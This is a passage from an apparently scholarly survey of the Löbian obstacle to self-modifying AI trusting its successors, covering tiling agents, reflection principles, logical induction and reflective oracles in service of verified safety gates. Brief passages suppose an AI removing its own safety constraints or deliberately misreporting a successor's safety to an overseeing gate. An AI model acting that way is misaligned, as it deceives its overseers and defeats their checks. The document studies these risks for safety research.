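If a plan for the dam leaves tomorrow's decision to the verifier, proving the plan safe today means trusting proofs that nobody has found yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a purer form of this problem in a 2013 paper for MIRI, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. In their scenario, an agent considers building a successor that reasons the same way, but the agent cannot prove that doing so is safe. They called this the Löbian obstacle. A design "tiles" if agents built to it can approve successors built to it, generation after generation, as identical tiles can cover a floor of any size.

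### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent runs a waterworks. It reasons in a formal system T and takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. The agent could build a faster successor that would follow the same rule when choosing the pump and valve settings. Building the successor is also an action, so the agent first needs a proof in T that building it is safe.

An agent cannot check each action of a more capable successor in advance, because it doesn't know what those actions will be. If it could work them all out, it would already be as capable as the successor. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and they call reliable reasoning about such successors "Vingean reflection". MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced their paper on Vingean reflection, describes the problem as part of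 keeping an "intelligence explosion" in line with human interests.

The agent therefore needs a general argument:

1. The successor takes an action b only if T proves that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. So every action the successor takes is safe.

T can prove the first line from the successor's program. The second line has the form □P → P, where P is "b is safe", and the agent needs it for every action b. By Löb's theorem, T proves □P → P only if it proves P, so T would have to prove every action safe, including unsafe ones such as pumping sewage into the drinking water. A sound T cannot prove that, so the agent is not allowed to build its successor.

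The agent refuses to build the successor even though the successor would take only actions that the agent would take itself if it had found the same proofs. The rule also causes trouble for an agent that builds nothing, because staying switched on until tomorrow is an action, and tomorrow's version will act on proofs that today's version has not seen. Giving the successor a stronger formal system does not help, because trusting that system would include trusting everything T proves.

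In the earlier examples, incompleteness made a checker refuse contrived programs, such as one that searches T for a contradiction. Here it makes an agent refuse to build a successor that reasons the same way, even though building one is among the most ordinary things a self-improving system might do.

### Delegating proofs and delegating actions

The obstacle is much easier to overcome if the successor only looks for proofs and leaves the original agent to act. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, considers an assistant that reasons in T and reports when it has proved an action safe. Under the strict rule, the agent cannot act on the report and has to check the proof line by line, even though it knows the proof will turn out to be correct. The obvious remedy is to let the agent take an action if it can prove either that the action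 is safe or that T proves it safe.

That remedy leaves gaps. The agent might prove "b is safe, or T proves that b is safe" without being able to prove either half. It might also prove that, for every n, T proves that the pumps are safe at step n, yet be unable to prove that the pumps are always safe. Artemov's consistency scheme has the same gap.

Weaver fills these gaps with a new notion, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. In Weaver's system, P implies that P is assertible, but no general rule allows P to be inferred from "P is assertible". The system can then prove that all its own theorems are assertible without running into Löb's theorem. The agent's rule also changes so that whenever P would permit an action, "P is assertible" permits it too.

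If the original system is sound, the new one never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency alone does not guarantee this, as Weaver shows with PA*, a system that is consistent but unsound. When extended in this way, PA* proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and an agent that used the extended system could justify anything.

Letting the successor act is harder, because the agent must vouch in advance for every judgement the successor will make. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, all of which have drawbacks.

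### A descending chain of systems

One way for an agent to trust its successor is to give the successor a weaker formal system. As before, T₁ is T with reflection axioms for T, T₂ is T₁ with reflection axioms for T₁, and so on. The axioms need a slightly stronger form here, with a variable for the action, so that one axiom covers every action. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can prove that whatever T₉₉ proves safe is safe, so it can approve a successor that acts on proofs in T₉₉. That successor can approve one that uses T₉₈. After 100 upgrades, the latest agent reasons in T, has no reflection axioms left, and can approve only a successor whose system is weaker than T. If T is Peano Arithmetic, the 101st upgrade must give up part of ordinary induction.

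The loss probably makes little difference to the pumps, because all 101 systems are likely to prove the same useful facts about them. The ability to approve upgrades does run out, but a large supply of upgrades is easy to provide, since a program can describe a system with a billion layers of reflection almost as briefly as one with a hundred. At one upgrade a second, a billion layers would last nearly 32 years.

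An anonymous reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker evaluating MIRI, suggested such a finite supply as an easier way out. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, replied that it helps "in a sense", but that MIRI wanted to know why the best available models of reasoning cope so badly with self-reference. He wrote that MIRI did not have arithmetical agents it wanted to run and was not simply refusing to pick a big number. The reviewer's suggestion is sound engineering, but it does not answer MIRI's question.

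### The parametric approach

Fallenstein's parametric approach uses one system for all generations. In a simple version, the system Tκ is Peano Arithmetic with an extra constant κ, which stands for a whole number that no axiom specifies. For every formula φ there is also this axiom:

if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

An agent that reasons in Tκ can therefore trust proofs in Tκ, but only after lowering κ by one in the statements they prove. If φ is 0 = 1, the axiom becomes "if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent". This does not contradict Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because Tκ cannot prove that κ > 0.

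We can show that the axioms are true by induction on κ. When κ is 0, the new axioms are vacuous, so whatever Tκ proves is true. When κ is 1, the axioms state that whatever Tκ proves is true when κ is 0, which we have just shown. The same step works for each larger κ, so whatever Tκ proves about κ is true for every whole number.

The agent now takes an action only after proving that it is safe through the next κ upgrades. To build a successor with the same rule, it must therefore prove that building the successor is safe through κ upgrades. If κ is 0, only the act of building has to be safe, which the agent can check directly. If κ is greater than 0, every action the successor takes comes with a proof in Tκ that the action is safe through κ upgrades. From this, the axiom lets the agent conclude that the action is safe through κ − 1 upgrades. The upgrade to the successor adds one, so building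 the successor is safe through κ upgrades. The agent can approve the successor, which can approve the next one in the same way, and no generation is weaker than the last.

The drawback is that the agent's own conclusion is weak. It can't even prove that κ is at least 1, so it can't rule out that the guarantee ends before the first upgrade. People who accept the argument that Tκ is right for every κ can conclude that the guarantee never ends, but they have to rely on reasoning that Tκ cannot carry out.

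Weaver's solution to the problem of delegated action also uses unspecified numbers, in an endless decreasing list κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on. The first agent has to prove that its action makes success "assertible that it is assertible that it is assertible", with κ₁ layers, while its successor has to prove this with κ₂ layers. No ordinary whole numbers fit the list, because whole numbers can't decrease forever. The axioms are still consistent, since any finite number of them can be satisfied together. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and doubts that the problem has a standard solution as currently posed.

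### Endless chains and the procrastination paradox

Another idea is an endless chain of different systems, each proving that the next is sound. Yudkowsky showed a flaw in this idea in a 2013 note on the "procrastination paradox".

Suppose someone must press a button once, on any day. A new agent takes over each morning, and it may either press the button or leave it to the next agent if it can prove that the button will eventually be pressed. Monday's agent reasons that Tuesday's agent will either press the button or prove that someone will press it later. Because Monday's agent trusts Tuesday's proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way and leaves the job to Tuesday's agent. Tuesday's agent reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so does every later agent, so nobody ever presses the button even though each agent has a proof that somebody will.

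The systems in such a chain are therefore unsound, though like PA* they may be consistent.

A participant in the online discussion *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* called the problem "infinite buck-passing" and suggested that discounting might solve it. Suppose that pressing the button loses 1% of its value with each day that the agent passes the job on. A press in the distant future is then worth hardly more than no press at all, so an agent that compares values presses the button today. But the participant wondered whether people want such values, since they imply that a civilisation that lasts long enough and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts forever.

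Many safety claims have the form "this never happens", and the paradox does not affect these. To trust the next system about such claims, an agent needs to prove only that the next system is consistent. The title of another 2013 note by Fallenstein states that this is possible: *An Infinitely Descending Sequence of Sound Theories Each Proving the Next Consistent*. One such chain consists of systems S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on, where Sₙ is Peano Arithmetic plus this axiom:

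if no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then Sₙ₊₁ is consistent.

If set theory is consistent, Peano Arithmetic can confirm the "if" part for any particular n by checking n + 1 numbers. So each system in the infinite chain proves that the next is consistent.

The consistency of S₀ itself is less obvious. The proof uses set theory with the added axiom "set theory is inconsistent". By Gödel's second theorem, this combination is consistent if set theory is. According to the added axiom, some number m codes a contradiction, so the "if" part fails at m and the axiom of Sₘ is trivially true. Sₘ is then consistent, which makes the axiom of Sₘ₋₁ true, and so on back to S₀. The combination therefore proves that S₀ is consistent. If S₀ were inconsistent, the combination could also prove that by exhibiting the contradiction, and would itself be inconsistent.

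An agent that uses this chain can approve successors forever without its arithmetic falling below Peano Arithmetic. It trusts them only on claims that something never happens, and that trust depends on set theory being consistent. Weaver described the two endless constructions in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper as clever but having "a nonstandard flavor", and that description fits this one too.

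### The Fallenstein–Kumar experiment

Fallenstein and Kumar's reflection principle for HOL, described earlier, uses a large cardinal to get from "HOL proves P" to P. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, they also tried to make such steps repeatable. Their example is an operating system that can replace itself, where neither the original system nor any later version may ever overwrite a certain file.

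A cautious design would require a proof that each new version behaves safely until the next replacement, and a simple comparison to confirm that it keeps the old proof checker and replacement mechanism. People verifying this design have to establish only once that the checker is correct and that its logic can be trusted. The more general design also lets an update change the replacement mechanism, and needs a reflection principle that can be applied repeatedly.

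Fallenstein and Kumar built one by counting large cardinals. Write Safe(t, v) for "version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates". Write LCA(t) for the assumption that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. The system installs a version v only if it receives a proof in HOL of

for every t, if LCA(t), then Safe(t, v).

Their principle is that if HOL proves this formula, then LCA(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v) for every t. Trusting the proof therefore requires one extra cardinal. People verify directly that the original system, v₀, is safe for zero updates. For t + 1 updates, assume LCA(t + 1). Any version v that replaces v₀ has come with the required proof, so Safe(t, v) holds by the principle. The replacement is itself one update and v is safe for t more, so v₀ is safe for t + 1 updates.

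So v₀ meets the same condition it imposes on its replacements. Each replacement uses up one cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to account for, and the two cancel out. This is the parametric approach again, with t in place of κ.

To conclude that the system is safe for any number of updates, we have to assume LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that assuming the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, an inaccessible cardinal κ with κ inaccessible cardinals below it, is more than enough. This assumption goes well beyond ZFC⁺, the set theory behind Lean, though set theorists commonly study it.

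The tools took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof scripts. They show that a proof assistant can carry out this kind of reasoning, which had previously existed only on paper. But Fallenstein and Kumar did not build a self-replacing system. An outside reviewer for the Open Philanthropy Project pointed out that the work had no case study and apparently no runnable proof checker inside HOL, which an actual system would need. Soares agreed, and reported that follow-up work had been slow because HOL needed further development.

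Fallenstein and Kumar also suggested an extensible version of HOL that would accept a new checker given a proof that the new checker is *sound*. The new checker could then be logically stronger than the old one, which Milawa's replacement rule does not allow.

### When a verification programme meets the obstacle

Whether any of this matters for provably safe AI depends on what the programme asks an AI to approve.

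| Arrangement | What someone has to prove | Is Löb's theorem in the way? |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed outside checker examines every action | That each action is safe | No |
| The AI changes but must keep the same checker | That the new version obeys the checker | No |
| A new checker accepts only what the old one could prove | That its proofs translate into old ones | No |
| A new checker uses the same logic or a stronger one, and the old one must certify it as sound | That whatever the new checker accepts is true | Yes |
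| The successor acts without a proof for each action | That its design keeps it safe | Only if the argument relies on the truth of what the successor proves |

Under the Tegmark–Omohundro plan, an AI could replace itself a thousand times without meeting the obstacle, because the human-written checker stays the same.

A successor's actions don't always need individual proofs. One short proof was enough for the valve controller because it was a simple calculation. The obstacle appears when the successor is a general reasoner and the only reason to expect its actions to be safe is that it will have proved them safe. A designer might want such a successor because sending every proof to an outside checker is too slow, or because the successor should be free to choose a better logic.

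*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) finds a related limit in computability theory. It considers an agent that adopts a modification only after verifying that it is an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use its own source code. Roughly speaking, someone can therefore write a modification that computes the verifier's verdict on itself and behaves badly if the verdict is favourable, so no verifier is right about every modification. The limit disappears if the agent chooses from a finite list of proposals and evaluates each for a bounded number of steps. Verification can work under those restrictions, but it doesn't cover what a successor does after the last step examined.

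### Whether real agents need such proofs

Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay by Paul Christiano, makes the most detailed case that the problem is not especially important. If an AI shares our values and estimates things as well as we do, it can estimate how good it would be to build a certain successor as it would any other quantity. It will sometimes be wrong, but not predictably too trusting or too suspicious. People, too, trust their own judgement because they have seen how often it was right, not because of an axiom, and they treat it as evidence that new facts can overturn.

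Christiano estimates that an AI would have to make "tens" of changes to itself. Ten improvements of 30% each make a system almost 14 times as productive, and by then its designs will have replaced the original ones. To keep the total risk below 1%, each of ten changes can have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, which is within reach of ordinary testing. The old version can also monitor the new one. Proof would be more attractive if the AI had to make a billion changes, because each could then have at most about a 1 in 100 billion chance of going wrong, and no test could establish that. If trusting a successor does turn out to be a hard problem, Christiano would leave it to AI systems that reason as well as people.

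The Open Philanthropy reviewers had similar doubts. One expected real agents to be "heuristic reasoners", which use logic when it is useful but do not run on proofs. Soares accepted that, and wrote that building practical AI out of reflective theorem provers was "in no way the goal". He argued that heuristics approximate an ideal, and that if the ideal fails, the approximation will probably fail too. He considered logic the best tool available for studying what happens when a reasoner thinks about its own computations.

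The sceptics are right that the theorem does not rule out real AI systems trusting their successors. It applies to agents that act only on proofs, which developers do not build. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* lists the obstacle among the reasons current alignment research does not rely on systems verifying themselves by proof. Soares's argument from approximation is weaker than it sounds, because a heuristic reasoner need not approximate a proof-based one. It could instead approximate a good probabilistic reasoner, and might then avoid the difficulty.

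But Christiano's argument starts from an AI that already shares our values, and a safety gate exists because nobody is sure of that. An AI that doesn't share them might deliberately give a false assessment of its successor. Christiano also assumes that AI design generally involves no adversary looking for rare faults, which is a poor assumption when the gate checks work from an untrusted AI.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) shows that testing has limits too. It studies software that lets a fixed language model act as an agent and rewrite parts of that software. The paper constructs two cases with the same starting agent, initial tests and first successor. The successor can improve further in one case, while no later change helps in the other. No test at the start, however large, can tell the two cases apart. The result assumes that updates may combine with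 the existing code in any way, and it concerns improvement rather than safety. But a similar pair of cases could differ in whether the second update is dangerous, so Christiano's method would require fresh tests after every change.

Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, suggests that an AI's lack of trust in its successor could be a safeguard. An AI that could improve itself has much the same reason to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear a more capable AI, since the successor might not share its goals. Salib argues that such AIs will therefore probably avoid self-improvement, but acknowledges exceptions for an AI that is too limited to notice the risk or that has solved how to align its successor. The argument doesn't depend on Löb's theorem, and it offers little reassurance when developers, rather than the AI itself, make the improvements.

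### Logics without Löb's theorem, and a turn to probability

Some recent work changes the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) studies the standard logics of knowledge and belief, in which □P means "the agent believes P". These logics usually assume that the agent believes every theorem, draws simple inferences and, if it believes P, also believes that it believes P. Löb's theorem follows from these three conditions once the agent can also consider self-referential sentences.

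If the logic also includes the reasonable assumption that the agent never believes a contradiction, the agent believes one. This follows from the same argument that derives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem from Löb's theorem.

Ahrenbach avoids this by dropping the assumption that an agent that believes P also believes that it believes P. The assumption is replaced with a weaker condition, that the agent believes P only if it does not rule out that it *knows* P. This blocks the derivation for belief, and it plausibly describes people, who are often unsure what they believe.

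Knowledge is more of a problem, because both of Ahrenbach's logics keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true and the rule that it knows every theorem. Richard Montague showed in 1963 that these two alone are inconsistent with self-reference. Let L be the sentence "the agent does not know L". If the agent knew L, L would be true, so the agent would not know it. The agent therefore does not know L. This proves L, so by the rule the agent knows L, which is a contradiction. Ahrenbach's logics therefore cannot contain all the self-referential sentences they were designed to handle.

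The repair for belief would also not help an agent that relies on proofs, because provability in a formal system of ordinary strength always meets all three of Löb's conditions, whatever axioms one chooses for belief. Ahrenbach does not discuss successors, and the new logics do not let an agent conclude that whatever its successor believes is true.

Abram Demski, who has worked on tiling longer than almost anyone, has moved away from Löb's theorem altogether. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's late-2024 call for people to join a tiling project, mentions nobody else still working on the problem. It treats tiling as a test for safety measures. It argues that if an AI would remove its own safety constraints when given the chance, its developers are in effect fighting it, even if they never intend to let it modify itself.

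In the comments, Demski writes of having "lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling". Demski now thinks that proving a safety property for every action is a worse plan than proving properties of the whole system, and that agents that maximise expected value are a better model than agents that wait for proofs. Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to be useful for cooperation between agents, but hopes to replace Löb's theorem there with Payor's Lemma. The lemma is that if a system proves □(□P → P) → P, it also proves P. Its proof needs neither a self-referential sentence nor the assumption that Ahrenbach dropped.

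Probabilistic results must account for an agent's inability to predict its successor exactly. Some earlier work avoided the issue by giving agents reflective oracles, which let them foresee what any other agent will do. Demski objects that it is easy to trust someone whose every action you can foresee. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines the case where the agent's knowledge of its successor's choices is off by some amount ε. In its derivation, the error carries through to the final result without growing, so modifying itself should never look more than ε better to the agent than staying as it is. Tiling also requires the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all possible self-modifications together.

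## Probabilistic reflection: systems that assign probabilities to their own beliefs

Löb's theorem is an obstacle for agents that act only on proofs. Several researchers have tried to get around it by letting formal systems assign a probability to every statement, including statements about those probabilities. A system that cannot prove that its own reasoning is sound might still assign that claim a probability close to 1.

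A regulator could use such probabilities only if someone can compute them and harm is in fact rare when its assigned probability is low. Most of the results below fail to meet one of these two conditions.

### The reflection scheme

Tarski's theorem shows that a consistent system of ordinary strength cannot define truth for its own language. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász published a draft that uses probability instead. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) described the draft as a "loophole" in the theorem.

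The aim is to add a symbol P to the language of a formal system T and assign a number P(φ) to every sentence φ, including sentences that contain P. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, an online guide to the paper, sets out two requirements. The first is coherence, which means that the models of T can be given weights that add up to 1, so that P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. A coherent P gives every theorem of T probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0.

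Coherence does not connect the symbol P with the actual numbers. A coherent assignment could give φ probability 1 and also give probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) = 0". The second requirement, the reflection scheme, rules this out. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The outermost P in the second half is the assignment, and the P inside the brackets is the symbol that stands for it. If the system gives a conjecture probability 0.93, it is certain (assigns probability 1) that this probability lies between 0.92 and 0.94, and also between 0.9299 and 0.9301. It need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.93.

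That small imprecision makes the scheme possible. Suppose the implication also ran in the other direction, and take a sentence G that T proves equivalent to "P(G) < 1". Then P(G) is below 1 exactly when the system assigns probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", which is exactly when P(G) equals 1. This is a contradiction, so no assignment satisfies the two-way version.

### "My probability is below one half"

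By the fixed-point lemma there is a sentence S for which T proves

S ↔ P(S) < 1/2.

If P(S) were below 1/2, then by the scheme the system would be certain that P(S) is below 1/2. That is what S states, so P(S) would be 1, a contradiction. If P(S) were above 1/2, the system would be certain of that and therefore certain that S is false, so P(S) would be 0, also a contradiction. P(S) must therefore be exactly 1/2. This value causes no contradiction, because the scheme only covers intervals with P(S) strictly inside them, and 1/2 is not strictly inside an interval that ends at 1/2. By the same argument, a sentence stating "my probability is below 80%" gets a probability of exactly 80%.

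We can conclude from outside the system that S is false, since its probability is not below 1/2, but the system itself cannot establish this. It assigns probability 1 to P(S) being within a millionth of 1/2, or within any other given margin, but only probability 1/2 to P(S) being below 1/2. In the models of T where S is true, the symbol P(S) stands for a number that is below 1/2 by less than every ordinary positive fraction, much like the extra "numbers" in some models of arithmetic.

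The system's ignorance about the scheme itself is more serious. Let R be the sentence "P is coherent and obeys the reflection scheme". The walkthrough notes that a contradiction follows if the system is certain of its own reflection principle. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a post on the Alignment Forum, shows that the system cannot even give R positive probability. One argument for this starts with a sentence U for which T proves U ↔ (R → P(U) < 1).

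1. If P(U) were below 1, the system would be certain that P(U) < 1. It would then be certain of U, and P(U) would be 1. So P(U) is 1.
2. T can carry out step 1 itself, with R as an assumption. So T proves R → P(U) = 1.
3. The system is certain of U, and therefore of R → P(U) < 1. It is also certain of the theorem in step 2. Both can hold only if R is false, so P(R) = 0.

The system is coherent and obeys the scheme, yet it assigns probability 1 to the claim that it is incoherent or violates the scheme. This is worse than T's position under Gödel's second theorem, since a sound T merely fails to prove its own consistency. The post came out of an attempt to have a system raise the probability it assigns to its own principle by repeatedly updating on evidence. This cannot work, because updating on evidence never raises a probability from zero.

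### A fixed point without an algorithm

Christiano and his co-authors proved that a suitable P exists. Their proof maps each coherent assignment Q to the set of coherent assignments that are certain that the symbol P stands for Q, to within every margin. An assignment that belongs to its own set obeys the scheme. To show that one exists, the proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Roughly, if a rule gives every point of a compact convex space a non-empty convex set of points, and the graph of the rule contains all its limit points, then some point belongs to its own set. The coherent assignments form a compact convex space, which is convex because a weighted average of two coherent assignments is coherent.

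The sentence S shows what happens in one dimension. Let q be the value Q gives S. If q is below 1/2, every assignment in the collection gives S the value 1. If q is above 1/2, they all give it 0. At q = 1/2, the assignments must place q extremely close to 1/2 but need not place it above or below, so they can give S any value from 0 to 1. The graph of these values against q therefore runs along the top, drops vertically at 1/2 and continues along the bottom. The vertical part contains the point where S gets the same value that Q gives it. The forecast about the town's reservoir had no such point because it could only be yes or no.

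Kakutani's theorem guarantees that the fixed point exists but gives no way to compute it. No program could compute any coherent P for a T with ordinary arithmetic. If one did, we could go through all sentences in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, choosing one whose probability, given everything accepted so far, is above 1/3. At least one of the two always qualifies. The accepted sentences would be consistent, include all of T, and contain every sentence or its negation, and a program could list them. Gödel's first theorem shows that this is impossible.

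### What goes wrong with successors

The scheme seemed to let an agent trust a successor that reasons the same way, to within a vanishingly small error. Benja Fallenstein and others found that it fails on the procrastination paradox, in which each agent leaves a button for the next one to press.

*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a simplified version. Each agent must press the button if the probability that a later agent presses it is below 1, and otherwise may either press or not. Suppose the probability of a press on Monday or later were below 1. Then the probability of a press on Tuesday or later would also be below 1, so Monday's agent would have to press, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to every day, so the only consistent assignment gives probability 1 to an eventual press, and no agent then has to press the button.

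This does not violate the laws of probability. A coherent P can assign probability 1 to "someone presses the button on some day" and probability 0 to a press on each particular day, because some models of T contain extra days that never arrive. Discounting late presses might remove this problem, but P(R) would still be 0. An agent that wants to justify a successor with the same P would naturally start from the premise that P obeys the scheme, but it assigns that premise probability 0.

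*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) drops proofs and studies agents that maximise expected value. Stuart Armstrong had observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that such agents would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* sketches some results showing that they would. In the first, an agent chooses a complete policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, and the value of a policy depends only on its outward behaviour. For every policy that includes rewriting the agent, another produces the same behaviour without any rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

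Demski and colleagues consider this result unsatisfying, since an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later judgement it cannot foresee. Their second theorem covers an agent that chooses one action at a time, which can be trapped by its beliefs about its own choices. Suppose it presses a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice, and receives $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability above 2/3, red has the higher expected value, and it may end up with $5 instead of $10. To prove the theorem, they assume that such traps do not occur. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and go on to look for weaker ones.

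Even with better assumptions, the theorems would show only that an agent, judging by its own estimates, keeps its decision rule. An agent with harmful aims would keep those aims as well.

### Logical induction

A coherent P must assign probability 1 to every theorem at once, however hard the proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that a computer can run, but its probabilities are incoherent at any finite time.

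We may not know what a computer will output for two reasons. Its input may depend on a coin toss that nobody saw, or we may know the program and the input but not have done the calculation, for example when the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Bengio's average over world models deals with the first kind of uncertainty. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for the second. It requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B, and 1 + 1 = 2 implies every true statement about the digits of π. A perfectly coherent reasoner would therefore have to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

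Logical induction works like a stock market. Every day a program publishes a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence, which serves as the sentence's probability. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A separate, slow process publishes theorems of the theory T. Traders are strategies that an efficient program can generate, and the amount they buy or sell varies continuously with the prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without bound, counting every outcome that the published theorems have not excluded. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

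Suppose the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" stayed at 20 cents for every n. A trader could keep selling shares. About one in ten would pay out $1, so the trader would gain roughly 10 cents a share on average, and the total profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better.

The construction again relies on fixed points. Because a trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, some prices leave it nothing to gain by trading. The algorithm combines the traders into one, including more of them each day, and sets prices at which this combined trader has nothing to gain.

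### What the prices imply about consistency

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if T is consistent, the probability a logical inductor assigns on day n to "T has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1 as n increases, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. The same holds for any other consistent system, including one stronger than T. For a series of inconsistent systems that a program can efficiently list, the probability assigned on day n to "the nth system is consistent" approaches 0, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by day n.

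The price of Con(T), which covers proofs of every length, never approaches 0 or 1. A trader with one dollar could spend 50 cents on Con(T) when the price falls below 1/2, another 25 cents when it falls below 1/4, and so on, buying at least one share each time. If the price fell to 0, the trader would accumulate an unlimited number of shares. T never refutes Con(T), so the shares might all pay out, and the trader would have exploited the market. The same strategy applied to the negation of Con(T) keeps the price from rising to 1, because T never proves Con(T).

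A safety gate that rejects proofs longer than a trillion symbols needs only the claim that T has no proof of a contradiction within that length, not the general claim that T is consistent. T can in principle prove this limited claim by checking every string up to that length, but doing so is infeasible in practice. A logical inductor instead assigns the claim a probability based on the pattern of failed attempts to find a contradiction, roughly the same evidence that leads mathematicians to trust set theory.

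A logical inductor can still become confident in a false statement if its axioms prove that statement. For example, PA* wrongly proves that a search for a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic eventually stops. A logical inductor run on PA* assigns this claim a probability that approaches 1, while the probability it assigns to the search stopping within f(n) steps approaches 0 for every computable f. A regulator who asked about the shutdown routine that waits for this search would get a confident wrong answer about whether the search ever stops, but a right answer about whether it stops within f(n) steps.

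### Self-trust in the limit

Logical inductors handle the one-half sentence much as the reflection scheme does. For each day n, there is a sentence stating that its own price on day n is below 50 cents. These prices approach 50 cents, because traders would buy if the price were clearly lower and sell if it were clearly higher. The price ends so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can reliably predict which side it will fall on.

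Today's price also matches the expected future price, with an error that vanishes over time. If a sentence cost 60 cents today and the market's own prices implied an expected price of 90 cents next month, a trader could expect to profit by buying now and selling then.

Having today's price equal the expected future price is weaker than self-trust. Suppose that a logical inductor gave a 50% chance to "the plan is safe, but its future price will be $0" and a 50% chance to "the plan is unsafe, but its future price will be $1". The expected future price is 50 cents, equal to today's, even though the future price would be exactly wrong in both cases. A further theorem rules this out. Roughly, conditional on a sentence's future price being above p, today's prices give the sentence a probability of at least about p. This is a probabilistic counterpart of □P → P, and covers any series of sentences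 that a program can efficiently list.

If a sentence states that its own price next month will be below 50 cents, learning that the price will be even slightly above 50 cents shows that the sentence is false. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, therefore states self-trust with only limited-precision access to future prices.

All these results hold in the limit, and the definition of a logical inductor doesn't constrain the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that we can set every price to 0 on the 23rd day and still have a logical inductor. We could do the same for the first trillion days, because a finite number of mistakes gives traders only a finite profit. A specific algorithm could behave better than the definition requires, but Garrabrant and colleagues write that theirs has "poor convergence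 bounds" and call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

No algorithm can guarantee a deadline for pricing every sentence correctly. Suppose a program named a day for each sentence, and the price on that day was on the correct side of 50 cents whenever T proves or refutes the sentence. Let D be a program that looks up this price and answers "likely" if it is above 50 cents and "unlikely" otherwise. By the fixed-point lemma, there is a sentence V that T proves equivalent to "D answers 'unlikely' when asked about V". D always halts, so T can prove which answer it gives. If D answers "unlikely", T proves V, and if D answers "likely", T refutes V. Either way, the price is on the wrong side of 50 cents, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to every computable way of assigning probabilities. Deadlines are still possible for limited classes of sentences,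 and a safety case that used logical induction would need a proven deadline for the sentences it relies on.

### Reflective oracles

An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) defines one that answers questions about programs that may toss coins and consult the same oracle. When asked whether a program outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

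Random answers let the oracle handle programs built to contradict it, as in an example from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). A program queries the oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would never output 1, and always answering no would be wrong because the program would always output 1. The oracle instead has to answer yes exactly half the time.

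*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses such oracles for players who reason about one another. If each player simulates the others, the simulations never end, but players who share an oracle can query it about the others instead. Bengio's proposal requires the true theory to be among the candidates even when the world contains the AI. The oracle helps here too, because a predictor that averages over all programs with access to the oracle can itself be one of those programs.

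Nobody can build the device as defined. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) notes that a reflective oracle can be limit computable, which means a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settle on the right answers. In general, though, nobody can tell when the guesses have settled.

### Heuristic arguments

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, which has tried to formalise how to make good estimates without proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) starts from mathematicians' habit of treating two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason why they are not.

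Twin primes are a standard example. Near a million, about 1 number in 14 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently, both would be prime about 1 time in 190. But if n is odd, n + 2 is odd too, and divisibility by 3, 5 and so on also links the two. Accounting for these links raises the estimate to about 1 in 145, close to the actual frequency. The calculation suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes, but doesn't prove it.

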